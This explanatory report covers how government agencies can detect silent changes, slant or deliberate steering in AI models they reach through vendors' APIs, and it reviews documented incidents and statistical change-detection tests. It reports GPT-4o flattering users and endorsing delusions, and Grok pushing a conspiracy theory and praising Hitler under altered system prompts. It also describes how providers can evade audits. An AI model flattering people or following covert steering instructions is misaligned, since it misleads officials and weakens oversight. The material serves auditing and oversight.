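# Detecting slant or steering in externally hosted AI models used for state decision support

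## What an institution sees through a vendor's API

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Government offices now use such models to summarise evidence, compare policies and draft advice. The strongest models run on their vendors' computers, and an agency reaches them through an API (application programming interface), which lets its software send and receive text. Engineers call this black-box access because the agency cannot inspect the model's weights (the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), the vendor's instructions to the model, or the material the model learned from.

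An official using a vendor's API sees only a fluent answer, even if the vendor has altered the model or the model leans toward one party, country or company. How much can an institution find out by sending questions and comparing the answers, and where does it need something stronger, such as contract rights or technical proof?

### Who is asking, and for what

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US federal government, signed agreements for OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes staffers using such tools for background research, memo drafts, bill summaries and first passes at correspondence. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as everyone else. *AI's growing role in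 rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that agencies' use of AI in rulemaking, the process of writing binding regulations, could make their decisions harder to explain and defend.

The British government built its own tool, Redbox. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, describes Redbox as a "wrapper", a government interface around models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 civil servants.

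Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular. He gives it loose thoughts, asks for structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. A British request yielded seven prompts from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, but the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Auditors who want to test a model on the questions officials ask therefore have few real prompts to work from.

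### The path of one request

Suppose a ministry analyst types, "Summarise the evidence on whether strict AI regulation helps or hurts competition, and give the minister three options." Several layers sit between that request and the answer, and different organisations control them. Together, these layers make up the served configuration, meaning everything behind a model name that shapes an answer.

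The first layer is the ministry's own application. The ministry, or an integrator (a contractor that builds the tool, as Accenture partly did for Redbox), adds a system prompt before the analyst's words, with standing instructions about role, format and what to avoid. The application may also do retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and pasting passages into the prompt. Whoever fills the store strongly influences which facts reach the model. The ministry can inspect this layer if its contract with the integrator allows it.

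Some customers go through a routing service or a reseller. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many vendors' models, ignored one of the settings that customers use to control reasoning effort on recent Claude models until 22 June 2026. The same request under the same model name could produce a different amount of reasoning before and after that date. On one route that the reseller APIYI documents, a customer who asks for no reasoning gets a medium amount, and an input of 14 tokens (words or parts of words) grows to 4,394, of which 4,224 are instructions. A careful customer would notice the extra tokens in the usage figures but could not read them.

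The next party to consider is the cloud host, which may offer models from several developers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude, Meta's Muse and DeepSeek models alongside Google's own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives six routes to Claude Fable 5.2, including two on Google Cloud, one managed by Google and the other by Anthropic. In the Anthropic-managed version, Anthropic operates the service while Google's systems handle access and billing, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). An agency that buys "Claude on Google Cloud" may therefore have to ask which company runs it. Hosts also decide where a request goes. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes global endpoints, which send requests wherever there is capacity, from regional ones, which keep them in a fixed area.

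The developer's software first matches the model name in a request to a specific model. Some names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" in August, October and November 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Other names are redirected when a model retires. Since 8 October 2026, Google (2026) has automatically routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies announced these changes, so neither was silent, but they would look the same as silent changes to an official who never reads release notes.

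Filters and tools can also affect the answers an institution receives. Claude Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers that can decline a request. If the customer has switched on fallback, an older model then answers instead. OpenAI sells a healthcare configuration whose web searches go to a dedicated index of medical sources. In a similar product for policy work, whoever compiled the index would influence which evidence ministers read.

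Finally, on the weights, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the model behind an ID "remains constant for the lifetime of that ID", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent. These promises are useful, but constant weights do not guarantee constant answers. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how two of its GPT-6 models encoded images, without changing the model names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

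### What the customer can still set

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* uses the phrase "The best thing about living in Toronto is the", after which the likely next words include "diversity" and "food". Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the only two candidates and that their scores are 2.0 and 1.5. The probability of token *i* is

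p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z is the score and T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1, "diversity" comes up 62% of the time. At T = 0.5 the figure is 73%, and as T approaches zero the software picks "diversity" every time. Two related settings, top_k and top_p, cut off the unlikely tokens before the draw.

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives a possible next word, here −0.47 for "diversity" (62%) and −0.97 for "food" (38%). If the API returns log-probabilities, an auditor can read both figures from a single query. Otherwise, the auditor has to repeat the query about 360 times and count the answers to estimate the 62% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

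Because the model chooses each token by a random draw, the same question can get different answers. Setting the temperature to zero was long the standard way to reduce this variation, but it never fully eliminated it. Customers of some models can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response. Answers can still vary because servers process many customers' requests together, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

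The leading models, which reason at length before they answer, no longer offer most of these controls. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature or top_p and returns no log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings across the GPT-6 family unless reasoning is off, and only some of the cheaper models allow reasoning to be turned off. An auditor could test one of those models with reasoning off, but the officials are probably using it with reasoning on, so the test would cover a different configuration from theirs. Anthropic tells customers to leave temperature, top_p and top_k out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2.

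Google's service ignores the three settings, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*. This is easier to miss, because an agency whose software asks for temperature zero still gets normal-looking answers and may believe its results are repeatable. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug, and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them.

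The customer still controls its own system prompt and how much the model reasons, with five levels on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 and three on Gemini 3.8 Flash. An outside test of these models therefore has to rely mostly on the text of a large number of answers.

### Where slant could enter a draft

To answer the analyst's request, the model has to put one option first, include only a few of hundreds of studies, and leave out nearly everything else. Any of these choices can favour a side even when every sentence is true. For example, a summary might put compliance costs under "evidence" and market concentration under "concerns raised by campaigners" without containing any error a fact-checker could correct.

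AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with prompts of the kind officials might write. One prompt contained two emails asking for help with testimony on AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supports. The draft reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation and the one to Merz's office favoured caution, each with "medium confidence". AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. The test doesn't quite support this, because the emails also voiced opposite worries and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Changing an assessment of evidence to suit the reader would be a serious fault in a briefing, though similar changes elsewhere had no such effect.

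Another test is cleaner because only the cited source changed. An argument for nuclear power scored 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, but 0.58 when it credited the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the foundation was unlikely to make such an argument. Suspecting a false attribution could be reasonable, but the task was to rate the strength of the argument, which was worded identically in both cases.

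### Small nudges, many offices

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that when offices in every branch of government use the same handful of models, a few companies can multiply their power with even slight nudges to the outputs, because each nudge affects all those offices at once. Redbox, for example, handles 30,000 messages a week. If a lean in the model changed an official's recommendation after one message in 200 (an invented rate), it would alter 150 recommendations a week, all in the same direction. Human advisers have leanings too, but these differ and partly cancel out, and their colleagues usually know about them. Agreement between offices can also mislead, because if they have all put similar questions to the same model, their apparent consensus may be one answer repeated many times.

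The think tank argues that the AI's initial choices can steer even officials who are heavily involved in revising its drafts. AlgorithmWatch adds that official guidance tells staff to review outputs but not how to spot slant that fact-checking doesn't catch. Nothing in a draft prompts officials to add an option it omitted, even though they can remove a weak one it lists.

The reply still has some force, because a specialist will often know what is missing, though a generalist with an hour to spare will not. The mechanism is plausible, but neither publication measures how much of a nudge survives revision. AlgorithmWatch's most dramatic example is the similarity between the US tariff formula of April 2025 and the answers several chatbots gave on trade deficits, and it concedes that the link can't be proved.

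### Changed, slanted or steered

Three different complaints about a model tend to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

A ministry sends the same energy question to a vendor's model every Monday. For months the model lists nuclear power first among the options, then one Monday it starts listing it last and continues to do so every week. Something in the served configuration has probably changed, but the ministry can't tell what, and the new order may well be fairer than the old one.

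Slant is unequal treatment. An auditor might describe a steel subsidy to a model twice, changing only the country from France to Brazil. The model is slanted if it keeps calling the French subsidy "industrial strategy" and the Brazilian one "market distortion" when nothing in the case justifies the difference. The slant may be unintentional and come only from the newspapers in the model's training data.

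Suppose an employee of the vendor adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to recommend the vendor's own cloud service in procurement advice. This is steering, meaning slant that someone introduced on purpose to favour an interest. To establish steering, an institution needs evidence of purpose, such as the line itself, which skewed answers alone do not provide. A check for changes would miss the line if it had been there since the first day of the contract, and would also flag an update that removed a slant.

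### How often a test is wrong

A model's answers vary from run to run, so any test based on them will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a prompt asks for two policy options, A and B, and the model has so far put A first half the time. An auditor repeats the prompt 100 times and reports a change if A comes first in 39 or fewer answers, or in 61 or more. If nothing has changed, the auditor will still report a change 3.5% of the time by chance. At that false-alarm rate, an agency that ran the test daily would get about 13 false alarms a year.

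If an update has raised A's share to 60%, the test detects the change 46% of the time. This probability of detecting a real effect of a given size is the test's power. With 400 repetitions and limits of 179 and 221, power rises to 98% while the false-alarm rate stays near 4%.

Small shifts are much harder to detect. If A's share moves only from 50% to 52%, the 100-answer test reports a change about 5% of the time, hardly more often than when nothing has changed. The auditor needs roughly 4,900 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. That would cost about $245 per prompt at OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra of $50 per million output tokens, assuming a thousand tokens per answer. Testing 500 prompts separately would cost more than $120,000.

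## When a model changes without notice: documented cases

An agency would pay for tests on that scale only if hosted models change without notice to customers, and several well-documented cases show that they do. The causes range from a retrained model to a compiler fault, and users usually complained before the vendor found the problem.

### What "the same model" means

Ordinary software has fixed versions. Two people can confirm that they have exactly the same program by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. The customer of a hosted model has no file to check. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. A model name has this property if it refers to the same served configuration on every occasion that matters.

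Let r(i; c) be the configuration that name *i* leads to on occasion *c*. The name is stable over a set of occasions C if r(i; c) is the same for every *c* in C. The set might cover a period, a country, a group of users or some mixture of these, so a name can be stable over an afternoon but not over a year.

An auditor who finds no slant in March may be right about the March configuration. But if the model name now refers to a different configuration, a ministry can't be certain that the finding applies to the model it uses in June. If a second auditor gets a different result in June, nobody can tell whether the first made a mistake, the two used different methods, or the vendor changed something in between.

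Some vendors attach more detailed labels to their answers. OpenAI uses system_fingerprint, a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer, and has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt from the same US account in batches of 100, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, so that any variation had to come from OpenAI.

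| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of these names include a date, and customers generally treat them as frozen versions. Even the most stable of the four returned 37 different codes in two months. Two gpt-4.1 answers picked at random from the whole period would have matching codes at most 7.2% of the time.

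The codes carry some information. The plain name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version and none with the May or November versions, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the plain name points to the August version. So the study is good evidence that serving configurations rotate constantly, even behind dated names.

Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes and did not compare answers, so their count does not show that the answers changed in any way an official would care about. They call a name unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and the code can't show whether a difference is material. A new code might reflect only a software patch on one group of servers, and OpenAI has not published what goes into the code. An agency that set an alert for new codes would get alerts almost constantly. OpenAI has also now deprecated the field and left it out of its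 newer interface.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared answers from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to see whether they had changed. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API at the time.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% accuracy in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt requested. On 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, GPT-4 chose an option 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June.

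GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all the poll questions in June, but 27% of its choices differed from those in March. Chance explains only a small part of this, since two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. The 27% figure may be the most important number in the study for a government office, because an official can see a refusal but a changed opinion looks like any other answer.

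In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing suggested it had lost ability. They were replying to the first version of the study, which had seemed to confirm many users' belief that GPT-4 was getting worse. A model acquires its abilities in a first round of training that takes months and that no company repeats for an update. Companies regularly repeat fine-tuning, a cheaper round that shapes how the model uses those abilities.

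Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that answered "prime" every time would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". This suggests that both versions were guessing, and that the update changed which answer the model favored.

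Chen and colleagues later added their own composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor picked composites with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently identify the easy ones when it worked in steps, and the June version, which answered without steps, could not. So users did lose something in the update, even if the underlying ability was still there.

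Results on programming tasks were also mixed. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, but only because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

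API customers had some warning. Tech.co (2023) reported that the plain name "gpt-4" would switch to the new version on 27 June, and that customers could keep using the March version until 13 September by requesting its dated name. But only customers who tested the new version themselves would have known that it no longer answered most opinion questions.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o without warning. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of it supporting delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It amended the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users had gone from the old model to the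 new one, then to the new one with a different system prompt, and back to the old one, all under the name GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to its training. In the final stage of training, software scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights to favor answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

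Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and overruled them. OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT.

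Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, describes the affected model as a custom GPT-4o used by ChatGPT. An agency that called a dated version through the API would therefore probably have avoided the problem, while an official with a ChatGPT subscription would not. Such flattery is a risk in policy work because it shifts each briefing toward what the reader already thinks. AlgorithmWatch's two draft replies similarly favoured opposite positions for opposite parties. An auditor who asked the model only neutral questions might find no slant toward either party and miss the fault.

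### Grok's system prompts, February to July 2025

The clearest political cases all concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users who inspected Grok's system prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Decoder (2025), a news site that covers AI, reported that this was one of the instructions for web search. The instruction therefore worked by filtering the evidence, and Grok could still accurately summarize the sources that remained.

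Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made it without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). But in tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used other controls, such as fine-tuning. An ordinary update or different search results could also explain the softer answers.

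At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball statistics and a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented the behaviour the same day, and it lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said in a statement that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began to publish its system prompts. X appears to have deleted many of the replies, so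 anyone studying them later had to rely on screenshots.

Over the 4 July holiday weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another new line told it to assume that media viewpoints are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update reactivated old instructions. Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off (Engadget, 2025, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

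xAI blames the outburst on the old instructions. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company also removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, so two changes came and went at nearly the same time, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The line was back a week later.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper isolated the effect of Grok's system prompts. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. The answers to more than half the questions moved to the right between the May and 11 July prompts, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

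One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it named the left. Between the two prompts, Musk had publicly promised to fix Grok after a user complained about its answer on the same subject, which is more direct evidence of purpose than most cases offer.

The business version of Grok, which runs without these prompts, gave far more neutral answers to the 41 questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. An agency that tested Grok through the API could have found no problem while users of X were getting slanted answers. The reverse could happen if a vendor added instructions only for government customers.

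Unannounced changes also hinder regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could produce sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general took action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

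API customers received worse answers from Claude for weeks in the summer of 2025, although Anthropic had not intended to change how it answered. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account. The first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on some of the Claude API servers, corrupted the output of three models between 25 August and 2 September. The third, a compiler error in the step that selects the most likely next tokens, degraded Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

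Users were the first to report that Claude's quality had dropped. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the decline began in early August, and Anthropic admits that it took too long to notice. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each fault behind the decline produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. In a series of status notices titled *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, and linked to a full technical account on 17 September.

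The routing fault would have been hard to detect from outside. Suppose, as an invented example, that it raised the share of answers putting option A first from 50% to 60%, but only on the misrouted requests. Even in the worst hour, the share across all requests would have risen to just 51.6%. An auditor would have needed about 7,700 answers, all collected within that hour, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Corrupted text is easier to spot, because a single answer with stray characters in the middle is enough to raise suspicion.

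### Cases from 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected users at different times between 4 March and 20 April. The first lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product and reversed it on 7 April after complaints.

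On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude continued with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

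Users again noticed the change before the vendor's own tests detected it. Stella Laurenzo, one of those users, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file). Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away (InfoQ, 2026). The comparison was possible only because records from before the change still existed. An agency could do the same if it stored its prompts and answers from the start, since records begun after it suspects a change would give it no baseline.

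None of the three changes affected the API, so a monitor that queries the vendor's API directly would have missed them. It would also miss any change made in a ministry's own application. The ministry therefore also needs to send test questions through the tool its officials use.

The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave API customers a few days' notice before sending all requests for its V4 Pro model to the smaller and cheaper V4.1 Flash from 14 September 2026. DeepSeek described Flash as better across the board on its own tests. A customer who had approved V4 Pro for a particular task would still have had to test Flash on that task, and DeepSeek offered no Pro model to go back to.

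The evidence for two other cases is much weaker. Both are users' reports without a confirmed cause, and they concern subscription products, not the API. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber to OpenAI's programming tool describes turning on its logs after it suddenly slowed down and finding GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a translator who had noticed a change of tone reports finding GPT-5.4 recorded against every message in an export of chats with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's support staff told the translator that they were looking into it. In both cases, the evidence came from a record that the vendor had produced and could have left out.

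### Deliberate or accidental, and could an outsider tell?

Someone wrote Grok's February and May instructions on purpose, and their aim is fairly plain from the text. xAI attributed both to individual employees acting without approval, which may be true, but nobody outside the company can check it. The "politically incorrect" line in July was company policy, and xAI published it.

OpenAI meant to retrain GPT-4o and Anthropic meant to shorten Claude Code's replies, but neither intended the results. Anthropic's faults of 2025 look like accidents, but an outsider who saw only the answers could not have ruled out something worse. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. If a company quietly served a cheaper model for one request in six to save money, its customers would see much the same thing, with somewhat worse answers some of the time and no obvious pattern.

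Grok held back criticism of Musk and Trump in both February and April, but its answers alone gave little evidence of intent. In February, users could read the instruction responsible, and xAI had to admit to it. In April, there was no such instruction to find, and the reason is still unknown. A statistical test might have detected both changes, but it could not have shown that the first was steering or whether the second was.

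The known cases are also unrepresentative, because they were discovered only when answers were strange enough for many people to complain, or when someone found a prompt or log that revealed the change. The May instruction was so clumsy that it affected replies about baseball. If its author had limited it to questions about South African land reform, a handful of policy analysts might have received a slanted summary, and probably none would have had reason to post a screenshot.

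## Tests that detect a change in a hosted model

To catch changes too subtle for users to notice, an institution can ask a model the same questions on a schedule and test whether the answers still follow the same pattern. Researchers have published several such tests since 2024. The cheapest cost a few dollars a year or less, but they depend on settings that vendors have removed from their leading models.

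### The hypotheses, and what to compare with

Let P(y | x) be the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* under the model that the auditor uses as the standard, and Q(y | x) the probability of the same answer from the endpoint today. (An endpoint is the address at which a company serves a particular model.) A change test decides between two hypotheses:

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt *x* in the test

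H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one of them

The auditor can observe only samples of answers, not these probabilities. Auditors usually compute one number from the two samples, which tends to be larger when the samples come from different models. They report a change if the number is larger than chance would normally make it.

The source of P limits what the test can detect. If the developer has published the model's weights, as Meta has for Llama, the auditor can run a reference copy and check whether the endpoint serves that model. Outside auditors can't do this for GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose weights are secret, so they have to take P from the endpoint's earlier answers. The test can then detect only changes since the first sample.

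### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a test that needs nothing but text. It uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia. The auditor collects ten answers per prompt from the reference copy and ten from the endpoint, all up to 50 tokens long. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the samples is then

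D = (average match within the reference sample) + (average match within the endpoint sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples)

Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose that two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 22, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 17. Then D = 20 + 22 − 2 × 17 = 8. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

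To test whether 8 is unusually large, the auditor pools all the answers, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and computes D again. The auditor repeats this a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D of 8 or more. The auditor counts a p-value below 0.05 as a change, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had altered themselves. They had quantised some, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and money, and had planted a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, in others. The median power was 77.4%. They also fine-tuned a model on computer code, and after only 42 training steps the test detected the change from the Wikipedia answers more than half the time. An update aimed at one subject can therefore be detected from answers about another, which helps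 testers who can't predict what a vendor will change.

Counting matches position by position can miss a change in advice. For example, a model might advise "raise taxes" half the time and "cut spending" the other half, then after an update advise "raise spending" or "cut taxes" equally often. The advice has reversed, but each word is as common in each position as before, so D is zero. Real answers are longer and would probably differ somewhere else, but a score of zero doesn't prove that two models are the same.

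In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Llama models, and 11 of them differed from Meta's published weights. The audits cost less than a dollar each. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and one of them was about as far from the real Llama as a different model would be. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and it states that the company did not see the results before publication.

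The same calculation works without a reference copy if the auditor uses the endpoint's earlier answers instead. It also works for a customer who buys a closed model from a reseller, with the vendor's own endpoint as the standard. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this approach to test unofficial resellers. One sold access to GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but its answers to mathematics and science questions differed significantly from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

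### One answer per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times is expensive and looks unlike normal use. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each question to the endpoint only once. The auditor runs the same question 100 times on a reference copy of the model and checks where the endpoint's answer falls among those 100 answers.

To score an answer, the reference copy ranks its whole vocabulary at every step from the most to the least likely next token. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores zero and an unusual one scores high. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any position among the 100. Over 100 questions, about ten answers should land in each tenth of the range. If 25 land in the top tenth, the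 endpoint is probably serving something else.

The Cramér–von Mises test turns this into a single number. Write the *n* positions on a scale from 0 to 1 and sort them from lowest to highest, so that r₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th lowest. Then

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The *i*-th position would be (2i − 1)/(2n) if all the positions were evenly spaced, so ω² grows as they bunch together.

Zhu and colleagues sent a varying share of requests to an altered model and averaged the test's power over all shares from zero to 100%. For models quantised to 4 bits per weight, the average was between 39% and 64%, somewhat higher than Model Equality Testing's on the same budget. At 8 bits, a milder form of quantisation, the test was nearly useless, and on two of the three models its average power was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

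The test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts. When the researchers secretly told a model to ignore its safety rules, average power was between 86% and 90%. This resembles the Grok cases, but an auditor should probably expect lower power there, because a prompt to ignore safety rules affects the tone of almost every answer, while a line about one politician may leave nearly all answers unchanged.

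Trivial formatting differences can also distort a test's results. On one company's endpoint, Model Equality Testing reported a difference every time, while the rank test rarely did. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every position in the comparison. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, Model Equality Testing reported a difference 21% of the time.

### Where tests on text fail

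A provider that secretly wants to save money can avoid detection in several ways. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried these against the known tests. Software that learns to recognise models by their style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but it was right only about half the time, no better than chance, when distinguishing a model from its quantised version. Asking a model "Who are you?" reveals at most its family and developer, and a system prompt can make it give a false answer.

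Standard benchmarks didn't help much either, because Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used multiple-choice knowledge test and its quantised version scored 77.8%. The most obvious check is to turn off random sampling and see whether the endpoint and a reference copy give identical answers. Over 100 questions, the two never matched, even with providers that had no apparent reason to cheat, because hardware and software differ between companies.

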